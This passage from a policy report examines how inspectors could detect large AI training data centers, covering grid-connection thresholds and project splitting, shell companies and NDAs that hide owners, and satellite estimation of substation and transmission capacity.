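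The rules also differ in how they treat growth at existing sites. ERCOT (2025) required a study when an existing site added 75 MW or more. Draft state rules, described in Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*, would also cover a site that reaches 75 MW for the first time, so a 60 MW site adding 40 MW would need a study but a 100 MW site adding the same amount would not. PJM's proposed registry would have a baseline for each large customer, which would let it detect both steady growth and a single big expansion.

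Few rules add up the loads of related companies at different sites. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) lists "aggregated demand clauses for companies and affiliates with multiple facilities" among the tools for regulators. A 2025 Maryland bill would have applied special rates to data centers with more than 2.5 MW at one location or in aggregated contract capacity, but it died in committee. Both measures are meant to keep other customers from paying for abandoned power lines, but they would also help an inspector.

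Texas law requires a large customer to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state if approval of one would lead it to change, delay or withdraw the other, according to Weil's *Senate Bill 6 Reforms Interconnection and Colocation Rules for Data Centers*. The rule is meant to expose duplicate requests. It would not necessarily expose a split project, because the parts don't replace one another.

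### How many pieces a cluster needs

To stay below a threshold, a developer has to split the load into pieces that are each smaller than the threshold. The minimum number of pieces is the load divided by the threshold, rounded down, plus one. For a 1 GW load and a 50 MW threshold, that is 21, because 20 equal pieces would each be exactly 50 MW.

| Total load | H100s at 1.8 kW each | Pieces below 75 MW | Below 50 MW | Below 20 MW | Below 10 MW |
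|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 MW | 72,000 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| 180 MW | 100,000 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 19 |
| 1 GW | 556,000 | 14 | 21 | 51 | 101 |

A cluster like the one Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 (the 180 MW row) could thus stay below the 75 MW Texas threshold with three requests for separate sites, so the threshold gives little protection against a project of that size. It works much better against a 1 GW campus, which would have to be split across 14 separate sites to stay below it, a large undertaking.

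The number of pieces also falls as chips improve. With Nvidia's GB200, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need roughly 90 MW, which could be split into two pieces, each below 75 MW.

### What splitting costs the builder

Each extra site needs its own land, substation, cooling, guards and technicians. Meta had frequent interruptions while training Llama 3, and a small site without technicians to make quick repairs would hold up the others. The developer also has to deal with more utilities, landowners and permit offices, and a delay with any of them can leave part of the cluster idle.

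More sites also mean more chances of discovery. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of finding a single 1 GW campus. If the campus is split into 14 pieces and the chance of finding each is an independent 15%, inspectors are just as likely to find at least one. With 51 pieces, 4.4% each is enough. Splitting therefore helps hide a campus only if the smaller sites are much harder to find. An inspector who finds one site still has to find the rest, although a shared owner or supplier may lead to them.

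Financial rules can give developers a strong reason to split a load into many small connections, even when they have nothing to hide. According to Holland & Knight, SPP has proposed that its region pay for upgrades at each new or modified delivery point, up to $500,000 per MW or $25 million, whichever is less. A 1 GW campus with one delivery point could get at most $25 million. If the cap applied separately to 21 delivery points of just under 48 MW each, the region could pay up to $500 million.

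### Training across distant sites

A company can easily spread some AI work, such as answering users' questions, over many sites. Training one model is harder to split because the processors have to keep combining their results. How well a split cluster can match a single one therefore depends largely on how much data the sites have to exchange.

Two sites training a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) might exchange two bytes per parameter. Each site would then have to send 16 terabits, which takes 16 seconds at one terabit per second. If each training step needs 20 seconds of computing and the sites wait for every exchange, training takes 80% longer. A connection 20 times as fast cuts the added time to 4%. Distance adds little delay, since light crosses 1,000 km of fiber in about 5 milliseconds.

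The other solution is to exchange data less often. If the sites in this example did so only once every 100 steps, the slower connection would add less than 1% to the training time. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the run may need more computing to reach the same quality. Google DeepMind published a method of this kind, DiLoCo, in 2023.

Large companies have used fast connections between sites. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, on processors in several data centers. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated fiber network linking its Fairwater site in Wisconsin to another in Atlanta for shared training jobs. The public demonstrations of training over ordinary internet connections were much smaller. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on roughly 100 H100s spread over three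 continents, about a thousandth of the computing equipment used for Grok 4. Methods have probably improved since then, so an inspector should not assume that low-bandwidth training will stay small.

Sites that exchange data constantly are easier to identify as linked, because they need high-capacity fiber between them, which somebody has to lay or lease. Sites that exchange data rarely can use ordinary connections, which leave much less evidence of a link.

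### Why small sites are harder to find

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory examined how small a site could be before inspectors would fail to detect it. They start from the principle that any place with enough computing power to break an agreement must be under inspection. Inspectors must therefore prevent violations at known sites, track new chips into inspected sites, and find existing chips that are hidden.

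They argue that as sites get smaller, the search for hidden chips is the first thing to fail. Inspectors at a known site can examine each chip and, in the worst case, shut off the power. New chips are also fairly easy to follow because TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. A search for hidden sites has no such starting point, and smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. If tracking new chips works, though, inspectors need to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began.

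| Size of site | Cooling equipment | Data centers of at least this size worldwide | Other customers that look similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, chip factories |
| 1 MW, or about 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
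| 0.1 MW, or about 100 | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 | Millions of mid-size US businesses |

The data-center counts are estimates from 2023, and nobody counted the 1 MW category directly. Koopmanschap and Barten inferred its range from the counts above and below it.

The 10 MW threshold matters because of cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s can fit into a building of 2,000 square meters, but it has to get rid of about 10 MW of heat. Cooling towers are normally economical only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings over about 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building is suspicious. At 1 MW the site can use the same chillers as a hospital, and at 0.1 MW it fits into a 12-meter container with nothing unusual on the outside. In a test, an image classifier also found every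 data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed the smaller ones.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. A data center's demand is high and nearly constant day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility can see this pattern in a 10 MW load, but a continuous 0.1 MW load is unremarkable. Even at 10 MW, a utility can't tell an AI data center from a cryptocurrency mine or a smelter by the size of the load alone. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, with an estimated total of 10,275 MW.

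Active concealment makes detection harder. For example, an owner who generates power on site leaves no utility record. Whistleblowers and human intelligence would then matter more, but a smaller site has fewer employees who could report it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not completely rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the larger one difficult to hide.

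Koopmanschap and Barten also try to put an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced worldwide to the companies that own them. Some of the other 4.5 million belong to known smaller companies, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for. This limit is weak because a million chips would be ten times the cluster behind Grok 4. The estimate also doesn't show whether the unaccounted-for chips are in one place.

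Their evidence has other limits, most of which they acknowledge. The 10 MW figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They call active concealment "under-investigated," leave out consumer graphics cards, and assume that inspectors face no legal or commercial obstacles. Their figure of 1 kW per H100 is also low for a whole site. At 1.8 kW each, 10 MW would run only about 5,600 H100s, though it could run GB200s equivalent to about 11,000 H100s.

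A developer who divides 130 MW into two requests of 65 MW avoids the Texas large-load queue, but each site is still more than six times the 10 MW minimum that satellites can reliably identify. The developer would need 14 sites to get below that limit. A project split to stay out of the queue should therefore still be visible, but inspectors would probably learn of it from construction instead of months earlier from a grid record.

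### Ordinary reasons for several requests

Many companies have good reasons to ask for several connections or keep a request small. A company may want sites near its users, rent space to different tenants, or use spare capacity on a local network that could not supply a large campus. An ordinary new data center would often fall below the Texas threshold.

A developer may also need separate connections for engineering reasons. For projects that entered the study process from June 2025, ERCOT does not allow a single failure, such as the loss of one line or of two lines on the same towers, to disconnect more than 1,000 MW of a customer's load. A multi-gigawatt campus is therefore likely to need several connections, and ERCOT's rules normally call for a separate study of each. ERCOT staff said in the *TAC Report* (2025) that the grid needed the limit for reliability but that they would reconsider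 the figure after further studies. ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025) explains that a badly placed fault in West Texas could make 1,500 to 2,500 MW of data centers and cryptocurrency mines drop off the grid at once if all were running at full power. The largest such loss ERCOT had observed was 432 MW.

SPP also requires large customers to send hourly forecasts of their demand, allow the operator to disconnect them remotely, and change their demand by no more than 20 MW per minute. A company that trims a project from 52 MW to 49 MW may simply want to avoid those requirements.

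### Checks that counter splitting

The simplest way for a government to check for splitting is to total the load requested behind each substation, or behind neighboring ones as New York proposes. This works even when the requests carry different company names, but only for sites that are close together. Texas could do part of this already, because ERCOT is collecting modeling data from utilities on all loads above 25 MW, including those too small for its large-load process.

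To link distant sites, the government could group requests by owner, including parent companies and affiliates, or by equipment order. A developer who divides a 1 GW campus into 14 sites still has to buy roughly the same number of chips and about as much cooling and transformer capacity, so suppliers may see a single buyer even when utilities see 14 customers. Tracking equipment orders works best for AI chips, because so few companies make them, and worst for ordinary air conditioning.

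**Fiber routes** are a useful clue if the sites train one model together. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the data exchanged during training normally stays on a site's internal network, where outsiders cannot see it. If a developer splits the cluster, some of that traffic must travel between sites. High-capacity fiber between two medium-sized sites with no obvious business connection would be worth asking about, though cloud companies also routinely connect their data centers.

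If a Texas project shrank below the threshold after engineers had begun to study it, ERCOT (2025) required the utility to take account of the completed parts of the study. An inspector with access to the study files could check whether the megawatts cut from the request had reappeared nearby under another name.

### Testing for requests just under a threshold

If many customers adjust their plans to stay below a threshold, unusually many requests should appear just under it. Economists call this bunching. An analyst can test for it by estimating how many requests of each size there would be without the threshold and comparing that estimate with the actual number. The figures below are invented.

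| Size requested | Expected requests | Actual requests |
|---|---|---|
| 55 to 64 MW | 17 | 17 |
| 65 to 74 MW | 13 | 31 |
| 75 to 84 MW | 11 | 3 |
| 85 to 94 MW | 9 | 9 |

There are 18 more requests just below 75 MW than the 13 expected. If requests arrive independently, the count would typically vary by about 3.6, the square root of 13, so the excess is about five times the typical variation.

If customers had only trimmed 80 MW plans to 74 MW, as many requests would be missing above the line as were added below it. Only eight are missing, so the other ten extra requests could be halves of larger projects, such as five that would have needed 130 to 148 MW each. An analyst could look for five missing requests in that range and for pairs of small requests with similar dates, designs or contractors.

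A cluster of requests just below 75 MW can easily arise even if customers aren't trying to avoid the threshold. Companies like round numbers, and builders often use standard blocks of equipment, so a popular 70 MW design would create such a cluster by itself. Comparing requests before and after a rule change would help to rule this out, and Texas is a good place to do it. From 2022 to December 2025, ERCOT's interim process applied to new loads of 75 MW or more, or 20 MW or more if they were beside a power plant. ERCOT then set the threshold at 75 MW for both. If customers respond to thresholds, requests of just under 20 MW beside power plants should have become less common after the change.

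No one has publicly documented bunching of requests below 75 MW in Texas, either before or after the 2025 state law that set that threshold. This is only weak evidence that developers are not splitting projects, because no test of the kind described here appears to have been published. ERCOT's public queue figures could not be used for one, since they leave out requests too small for the large-load process. The rush of gigawatt-scale applications in early 2026 shows that developers who need very large amounts of power are still willing to ask for it openly. However, a country trying to evade a treaty would have a much stronger reason than these developers to keep its requests small.

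## Shell companies, code names and confidentiality rules

Developers who make public requests for large amounts of power often use an unfamiliar name. The company behind a US data center may form a new subsidiary, give the project a code name and have local officials sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Outsiders can then follow a site for months without knowing whose it is.

### Ordinary reasons for secrecy

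Developers say they need NDAs to keep other buyers from getting the properties they want first, according to an environmental advocate quoted in FOX 9's *'It was really a breach of trust'*. Buyers who insist on secrecy may still offer high prices. In Mason County, Kentucky, a man who refused to give his name offered a farmer $10 million for 250 acres, 35 times what the farmer had paid in 1988, and wanted the farmer to sign an NDA, according to Kainz (2025) in *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*.

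Competition is another reason for secrecy. Susan Bourgeois, who runs Louisiana's economic development agency, told Type Investigations for *A muzzle on elected officials* (2026) that a business may not want its rivals to know which region it is considering. A company comparing several states also doesn't want Louisiana to know what Mississippi has offered. Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, a nonprofit, objects that this secrecy mostly helps the company, because states that can't compare offers have less power to negotiate.

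Developers and officials also fear opposition. The head of Mason County's industrial development authority said he would gladly tell residents everything, but worried that an argument on Facebook would scare the company away. That fear has since become more reasonable, as at least 14 Ohio municipalities passed bans or restrictions on data centers in November 2026 (Saxena, 2026, *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*).

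### How the secrecy works

A developer usually starts by forming a shell company, a limited liability company (LLC) that buys the land, signs the contracts and applies for permits. This is legal and common in real estate. States such as Delaware and Nevada do not require the founders to disclose the owners or directors (Quartz, 2026). In Arkansas, two Delaware companies, Willowbend Capital and Forgelight Ventures, turned out to be fronts for Google, and Willowbend had submitted Google's permit applications.

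Code names keep the company's name out of agendas and emails. Louisiana's agency has used "Project Gondor" and "Project Fast and Furious". A code name can also help a searcher, because it is an unusual word to look for in the files of several offices.

NDAs prevent the people who know more from sharing it. Louisiana's standard agreement bars officials from naming the company or disclosing any information about the project, and Meta made everyone in its negotiations sign its own agreement as well. Kainz found that some agreements last for years and require local governments to release as little as public-records laws allow. Under these agreements, the government must also warn the company before releasing a document, so that the company has time to object. Even a person who signs may know very little. FOX 9 reported that a county commissioner in Minnesota signed an NDA without knowing that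 the company was Google.

Vague wording can hide a project even without a confidentiality agreement. The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy told Kainz that cities' environmental reviews often avoid the words "data center". A keyword search for that term would miss those reviews. The Center also said that residents of Farmington, Minnesota, learned what was coming only six months into the planning.

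But a small legal change can be an early clue to a project. Menomonie, Wisconsin, signed an NDA with a shell company called Balloonist LLC in February 2024, according to the nonprofit newsroom Wisconsin Watch. Two months later, the city council defined "warehousing" in its land-use ordinance to include data centers. The city announced a $1.6 billion data center proposal in July 2025, 15 months after the amendment.

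### Rules that keep the files closed

NDAs bind people, while separate rules, such as ERCOT's protection of customer-specific information, close the records.

Federal law also lets FERC withhold "critical energy/electric infrastructure information" (CEII), which covers specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information that could help someone plan an attack on the grid. Researchers can apply for access if they explain why they need it and agree to keep it confidential. The definition excludes information that simply gives the general location of infrastructure. CEII rules can therefore keep outsiders from reading a detailed network model, but they are a poor reason to hide that a utility plans a substation near a particular town.

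State public-records laws have their own exemptions. Kentucky exempts records about a business's prospective location if nobody has publicly disclosed its interest in locating there. Officials used this exemption to refuse requests from NBC News and a Mason County resident. In Virginia, Orange County at first withheld two NDAs under an exemption for proprietary information that companies supply in confidence, according to SWVA Today.

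Sometimes the exemption hides a project's figures even when the company is known. Google openly bought 312 acres in Botetourt County, Virginia, but the local water authority redacted the data center's expected water use from contracts requested by a news outlet (WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026)).

In a regulatory case, the utility typically files complete documents for the commission and redacted versions for the public. Commission staff can read the customer's exact demand, and so can some other parties. Kunkel was evidently one of them, since Kunkel's testimony in the Louisiana case was redacted. According to the radio station ALT 92.3, the Louisiana commission's executive secretary had also signed an NDA, though one commissioner said the secretary had not signed on the commissioners' behalf.

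Regulators don't see everything, however. Entergy refused to tell the parties whom it had negotiated with, calling the names confidential and irrelevant, according to Alliance for Affordable Energy and Union of Concerned Scientists' *Peremptory Exception and Motion to Declare Laidley, LLC and Meta Platforms, LLC* (2025). It also refused to name the customer's officers or give the customer's headquarters address, and it did not ask the commission to approve its service contract with the customer. A witness for Entergy testified that the site would run nearly around the clock, but most data centers do.

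### How common the agreements are

The most systematic survey covers Virginia, where Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and his student Viktor Newby sent public-records requests to every locality with an existing or proposed data center. Of 31 localities, 25 (81%) had at least one NDA with a data-center company, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*.

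The project began with a few localities around Fredericksburg. Uphaus reported in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* that their non-disclosure agreements often covered the development's size and its energy and water demand. One county blacked out the company's name, and another had signed an agreement with a party identified only as "The Company".

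The 81% is the share of localities with at least one NDA, although Wisconsin Watch reports it as a share of projects. A county with ten data centers and one NDA counts the same as a county with an NDA for every project. The figure may be too high because some of Amazon's agreements may have been for warehouses. It may also be too low, since Bonds thinks the survey missed some NDAs because localities can define them in ways that keep them out of public records.

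Counts from other places are rougher. Kainz reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states and found NDAs and apparent shell companies in a majority, but gave no exact share. Controversial projects are also more likely to attract reporters, which may skew the count. Wisconsin Watch found NDAs in four of seven major Wisconsin projects. One of the other three was in DeForest, where village staff worked with the developer and the utility for seven months before the public announcement. The absence of an NDA is therefore weak evidence that a project is public.

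In Louisiana, public-records requests turned up NDAs signed by at least 54 elected officials, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). The signers include 77% of the state Senate, according to the radio station KPEL. Type Investigations found that no elected official signed such an agreement with the state's development agency during the previous governor's last four years. Some of the agreements concern a steel mill and a golf tournament rather than data centers.

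### Who was behind the name

Meta's Louisiana project was in the name of Laidley LLC. The company was formed in Delaware on March 15, 2024, and registered in Louisiana on July 24, according to the two advocacy groups' motion. Governor Landry personally signed an NDA with it on April 23, before the Louisiana registration. The copy reporters obtained still had the company's name blacked out, although Meta had announced the project in December 2024 (WRKF's *Gov. Jeff Landry personally signed an NDA with Meta* (2026)).

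On November 15, 2024, Floodlight described the site and the planned power plants in *Huge gas plant eyed to power mystery $5B Louisiana data center* but could not name the company. Axios named Meta four days later, relying on its source. That was 118 days after Laidley registered in the state and 20 days after Entergy applied to build the plants. By March 2025, the advocacy groups could cite testimony from Entergy Louisiana's chief executive that Laidley was a Meta subsidiary.

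A corporate filing linked Meta to a data center proposed in Piqua, Ohio. When the city commission fast-tracked "Project Klondike" in November 2025, residents knew the developer only as J5 LLC. Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* found that J5's annual filing in Nevada gave the address of a building at Meta's headquarters in California and listed David Kling, then a lawyer at Facebook, as J5's manager. A 2021 document shows Kling in that job, so the filing probably predates the Piqua proposal by years. Meta did not respond to a request for comment.

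Hunterbrook then looked for other companies that shared J5's paperwork. Pamela Gregorski, who works for a firm that handles company registrations, had signed for J5. A public database lists her as an officer of 78 companies, and Hunterbrook linked six of them to data centers. Four of the six, including Laidley, were already known to be Meta's. The shared signatory is a useful lead but doesn't prove common ownership, because a registration agent can work for many unrelated clients. One of the six, Hatchbo LLC, has rented 500 MW of power equipment, and nobody has confirmed who owns the company. Hunterbrook's investment affiliate said it held no positions related to the article.

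A one-page county memo from 2023 named Amazon Web Services as the company behind "Project Blue", a $3.6 billion proposal outside Tucson, Arizona. The connection became public through a leak, and the local outlet Arizona Luminaria published it in July 2025. NBC News obtained the memo through a public-records request. The county therefore had the company's name on file for at least a year and a half before the public learned it.

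In Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, Meta used two shell companies. The city's development corporation signed an NDA with one of them, Balloonist, on December 1, 2023, that barred it from disclosing even that the project existed. The following July, the city council approved an agreement with the other, Degas LLC. In November 2024, the council created a special tax district for the site. The agreement mentioned a data center, but the agenda and minutes did not. The public announcement came in February 2025, and a news report named Meta as the likely owner in April. Meta confirmed this in December, two years after the NDA.

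The table compares the time between the first clear public sign of each project and when a name became public. For New Carlisle, it uses the dates of AEP's slides and Amazon's confirmation.

| Project | First clear public sign | Name became public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richland Parish, Louisiana | Utility's application, October 30, 2024 | November 19, 2024 | 20 days |
| Beaver Dam, Wisconsin | Announcement, February 2025 | April 2025 | About 2 months |
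| Piqua, Ohio | City resolution, November 2025 | March 2026 or later | At least 3 months |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Grid plan, October 21, 2023 | April 25, 2024 | 6 months |
| Mason County, Kentucky | Utility's records, July 2025 | Not by October 28, 2025 | Unknown |

Where somebody identified the company, it took weeks or months, much less time than it takes to build a large campus. The sample is biased, though, because it leaves out shell companies that nobody has unmasked.

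Inspectors may need to check a site's ownership more than once, because it can change within a year. On August 20, 2025, the day the Louisiana commission approved Entergy's plants, a company called Beignet Investor registered in Delaware. It is now Laidley's parent, according to the environmental law group Earthjustice, and private investors own 80% of the holding company for the data center.

### New disclosure rules

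States have begun to limit this secrecy, mainly because residents want to know about water, electricity and taxes. In September 2026, California's governor signed seven data-center bills, including one on reporting and one on disclosure of water use (CBS News, *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities*). In August, Pennsylvania's governor barred agencies under him from signing NDAs with data-center developers (Tom's Guide, *States are starting to ban the secrecy behind AI data centers*). A broader bill in the Pennsylvania General Assembly, *Senate Bill 1408* (2026), would prohibit certain NDAs between public agencies and data centers, and had cleared a committee by early October.

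Local rules can be stricter. After the dispute over Project Blue, Pima County decided that NDAs would expire 90 days before any county body votes on a project, and that the county must then disclose all the details, according to AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*. This gives residents three months to react to a proposal, but early warning requires the information when the company first asks for power.

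Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI promised in 2026 to stop using NDAs with local governments, Saxena reports. The promises don't always cover partners and contractors. One OpenAI project in Wisconsin, for example, is still subject to two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency. A ban on NDAs also wouldn't stop a developer from using a shell company.

Louisiana's utility commission, by contrast, voted 4–1 in December 2025 to speed up approval of power plants for industrial projects such as data centers, which gives outsiders less time to find out who the customer is.

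### What stays hidden

Secrecy rarely hides a data center's location for long, because the developer needs land, zoning and power lines there. It often fails to hide the power demand too, at least when the utility has to build something large. In Mason County, officials would not release their files and the company remained anonymous, but the local power cooperative's records described a "2.2 gigawatt data center load" by 2031, enough to run about 1.2 million H100s at 1.8 kW per chip. Power demand is easier to hide for smaller projects, because many local NDAs cover it and the utility may not need new plants or long lines.

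The owner is easier to hide, usually for a few months. The tenant can stay secret for longer, because developers want to keep possible tenants' names confidential and, as Epoch AI notes, AI companies' deals to rent computing are often secret. The site's purpose is the hardest to establish, partly because the utility and the regulator may not know it either. An inspector who knew only a site's location and power demand could still decide that it was worth visiting, but would have little basis for telling a cloud company's campus from an AI training site.

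All of this secrecy is commercial, and a government can lift it by changing its records law, ordering a utility to open its files or, as Texas did in 2026, having the grid operator question hundreds of developers about their projects and owners. An inspector working with a cooperative government could learn in days what reporters took months to find.

Secrecy is harder to break when the state keeps it. Riegel reports that Louisiana's governor had his cabinet and key legislators sign NDAs, so the state was protecting Meta's secret as well as its own bargaining position. But the project also needed approval from an elected utility commission and a deal with a local finance authority, and both left public records. A government that controlled the utility, the regulator and the land office could keep all of those files closed, and an inspector could not open them by forcing a company to give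 its name.

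## Substations and power lines seen from outside

Permits, dockets and grid plans help only where a government or company lets outsiders read them. Commercial satellites can photograph outdoor electrical equipment in any country without its cooperation. A connection for hundreds of megawatts needs a lot of this equipment, which analysts can use to look for a site and estimate how much power the site could draw.

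### What a large load needs on the ground

A large data center takes its power from high-voltage lines because they need less current to deliver the same power. Delivering 1 GW at 34.5 kilovolts (kV), a common voltage for local distribution, would take nearly 17,000 amperes (A) and many thick cables. At 345 kV it takes about 1,700 A, which a single transmission line can carry.

If a suitable line passes nearby, the utility can cut it and run both ends into a new switching station, so the customer still has power if one side fails. A short line connects the switching station to the customer's substation. If no suitable line is near, the utility has to clear a corridor and put up towers.

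The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how substations and switching stations look from above. In the United States, they are flat gray lots with steel frames and long metal bars that carry the current. Only substations normally have transformers, which look like large boxes. Utilities often put substations indoors in China and may do so in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, so an analyst may see only a plain building with power lines leading to it.

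### What images of different sharpness show

An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with 10 m pixels, while companies such as Airbus and Vantor sell images with pixels of about 30 cm. The substation and transformer sizes in the table are assumed typical values.

| Feature | In a 10 m image | In a 30 cm image |
|---|---|---|
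| Cleared land | A change of color | Vehicles and trenches as well |
| Data hall | Outline and roof | Equipment on and around the building |
| Line corridor | A strip through forest, hard to see on open ground | Towers and sometimes wires |
| Substation, 150 by 200 m | A patch of about 300 pixels | Steel frames, metal bars and transformers |
| Transformer, 10 m long | About one pixel | About 33 pixels long |
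| Cooling-tower fan, 5.5 m wide | Half a pixel | About 18 pixels wide |
| Backup generators | Not distinguishable | Rows of narrow boxes |

Coarse images can be ambiguous even about large features. A Sentinel-2 image of a data center site in Ajman, UAE, from October 14, 2024, showed the outline of the plot and a dark line across the ground. Only a sharper image taken a month later showed that the line was the start of a paved road.

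Sharp images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Covering Texas once would cost over $10 million even at the lowest price. Analysts can save money by searching free images for cleared land and buying sharp ones only of suspicious places. Epoch AI did something similar after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. Its researchers searched images of the county, found a large, newly cleared area and recognized the buildings because they resembled Amazon's campus in Indiana.

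Software could do some of this searching. *Improving satellite imagery segmentation using multiple Sentinel-2 revisits* (2024) compared models that outline substations in images from more than 27,000 locations. *Comparing Object Detection Models for Electrical Substation Component Mapping* (2025) covers the parts inside a substation, using 1,389 sharper, hand-labeled images. A program that compared images from two dates could list the new substations in a whole country, including those built for towns, factories and solar farms.

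### When the equipment appears

The Federation of American Scientists gives the usual order of construction as clearing, layout of the halls, foundations, steel frame, roof and outer walls, followed by cooling equipment and substations shortly before startup. At New Carlisle, a finished roof gave five to nine months of warning, so a customer's own substation, which usually comes later, may often give less.

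The utility's work can start earlier because it follows a separate schedule. AEP allowed 26 months to design and build its two New Carlisle stations, but satellite images can show only the part of that time when crews are working on site.

At Colossus 1 in Memphis, xAI began computing before the site's large substations were finished. In July 2024 the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, published a satellite image marking the site of a "future" 150 MW substation. xAI switched on its first processors that September, using gas turbines for power. By May 2025 the new substation was supplying 142 MW, and a second, due to supply another 150 MW that fall, was under construction. An inspector relying on the appearance of a large substation would have detected the start of computing months late.

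Images can also show that a company's schedule is wrong. Khazna, the developer of the Ajman site, announced in October 2024 that the data center would be running by the third quarter of 2025. On April 21, 2025, it said that the steel structures were complete and that the first phase would be finished in December 2026. But an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and part of the main building still had no steel in late August.

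It is harder to tell from above when a finished building starts computing. Satellites record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan leaves colored smudges in the image. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats these smudges and the cars parked at the entrances as strong evidence that two buildings are operating. Epoch AI used the same sign in August 2026 to judge that a Huawei building in Hohhot, China, was running.

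Thermal images can also provide evidence, though they are better at showing that a site is running than that it runs AI. SatVu (2025), a company that sells them, published one with 3.5 m pixels showing heat at the cooling systems and substations of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), data centers in use may stay in a narrow temperature range all day because their chips run constantly. The same would be true of most bitcoin mines.

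### Estimating capacity from lines and transformers

Transmission lines carry three alternating currents, and the capacity of a line is its voltage times its current times the square root of three, or about 1.73. For a 345 kV line that can carry 2,000 A:

1.73 × 345,000 V × 2,000 A ≈ 1.2 billion volt-amperes, or 1.2 GVA

Volt-amperes include current that does no useful work. Assuming a typical 95% of the current is useful, the line can deliver about 1.1 GW. The table applies the same assumptions to other voltages and converts the results to a number of H100s at 1.8 kW each.

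| Line voltage | Capacity at 2,000 A | Useful power | H100s it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 138 kV | 0.48 GVA | 0.45 GW | 250,000 |
| 230 kV | 0.80 GVA | 0.76 GW | 420,000 |
| 345 kV | 1.2 GVA | 1.1 GW | 630,000 |
| 500 kV | 1.7 GVA | 1.6 GW | 910,000 |

An analyst can estimate the voltage from a sharp image because higher voltages need longer insulators, taller towers and wider corridors. The current is harder to estimate because it depends on the number and thickness of the wires and on how hot the utility lets them get, so real lines can carry much more or less than 2,000 A.

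An analyst can estimate a substation's dependable capacity by judging each transformer's capacity from its size and adding up all but one. Utilities normally have enough spare capacity to keep supplying the customer if a transformer fails, so a site with four 300 MVA transformers would have 900 MVA of dependable capacity. If two of the 345 kV lines described above supplied the site, either could carry that load alone, so the transformers would set the limit at about 860 MW, or 475,000 H100s.

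Both methods estimate the most power the equipment can deliver, which is usually more than the site uses. Developers often size equipment for halls that will open years later. Some lines carry power past the site to other customers, and a long line may become unstable before its wires overheat. At Colossus, the first 150 MW included 8 MW from an existing utility substation next door, and the size of that substation would have revealed little about how much of its power went to xAI.

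The estimate can also be too low. A government in a hurry could run all four transformers in the example without a reserve, which would raise the limit to about 1,140 MW. An inspector who wants to know the maximum power from the grid should therefore count every transformer. Any turbines on the site would add to that figure. Buried cables are also easy to miss.

Comparing a substation with similar equipment of known capacity gives a better estimate than calculating its capacity from scratch. The third substation at Colossus looked about as large as the one the utility had listed at 150 MW, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred the same capacity, which matched the 150 MW that xAI had requested there. But an inspector abroad may have no published figure for a nearby substation to compare against.

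### Telling a data center from a factory

A steel mill or chip factory may need a substation as large as an AI data center's, so an analyst also has to look at the equipment around the building. Modern AI data centers produce so much heat that their cooling units usually stand outside or on the roof. Backup diesel generators usually stand in a row along the walls. Epoch AI finds that cooling units, generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data center from a factory or warehouse. A big building with trucks and loading bays along its sides and none of this equipment is probably a warehouse.

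Cooling towers have a few fans several meters wide, while air-cooled chillers are smaller boxes with many little fans. Backup generators have no fans on top, and gas turbines have round exhaust stacks. Backup generators may also help distinguish data centers from bitcoin mines, which can usually tolerate shutting down when the power fails, but this sign is getting weaker as the largest AI sites install less backup.

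Koopmanschap and Barten take their 10 MW detection limit from Clymer's 2025 image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into those with and without a data center. The classifier scored perfectly above 10 MW, but the strength of this evidence for the limit depends on how many large sites the sample contained. A perfect score on 20 large sites would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 86%, while on 200 sites the lower limit would be about 98.5%.

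False alarms matter just as much in a search of a whole country. Suppose a classifier finds all 1,000 data centers among a million large buildings and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Inspectors would get about 11,000 alerts, only 1,000 of them real. If one in 50 of the false alarms had a new high-voltage substation nearby, keeping only buildings with one would reduce the false alarms to about 200, but it would also remove any real data center without one.

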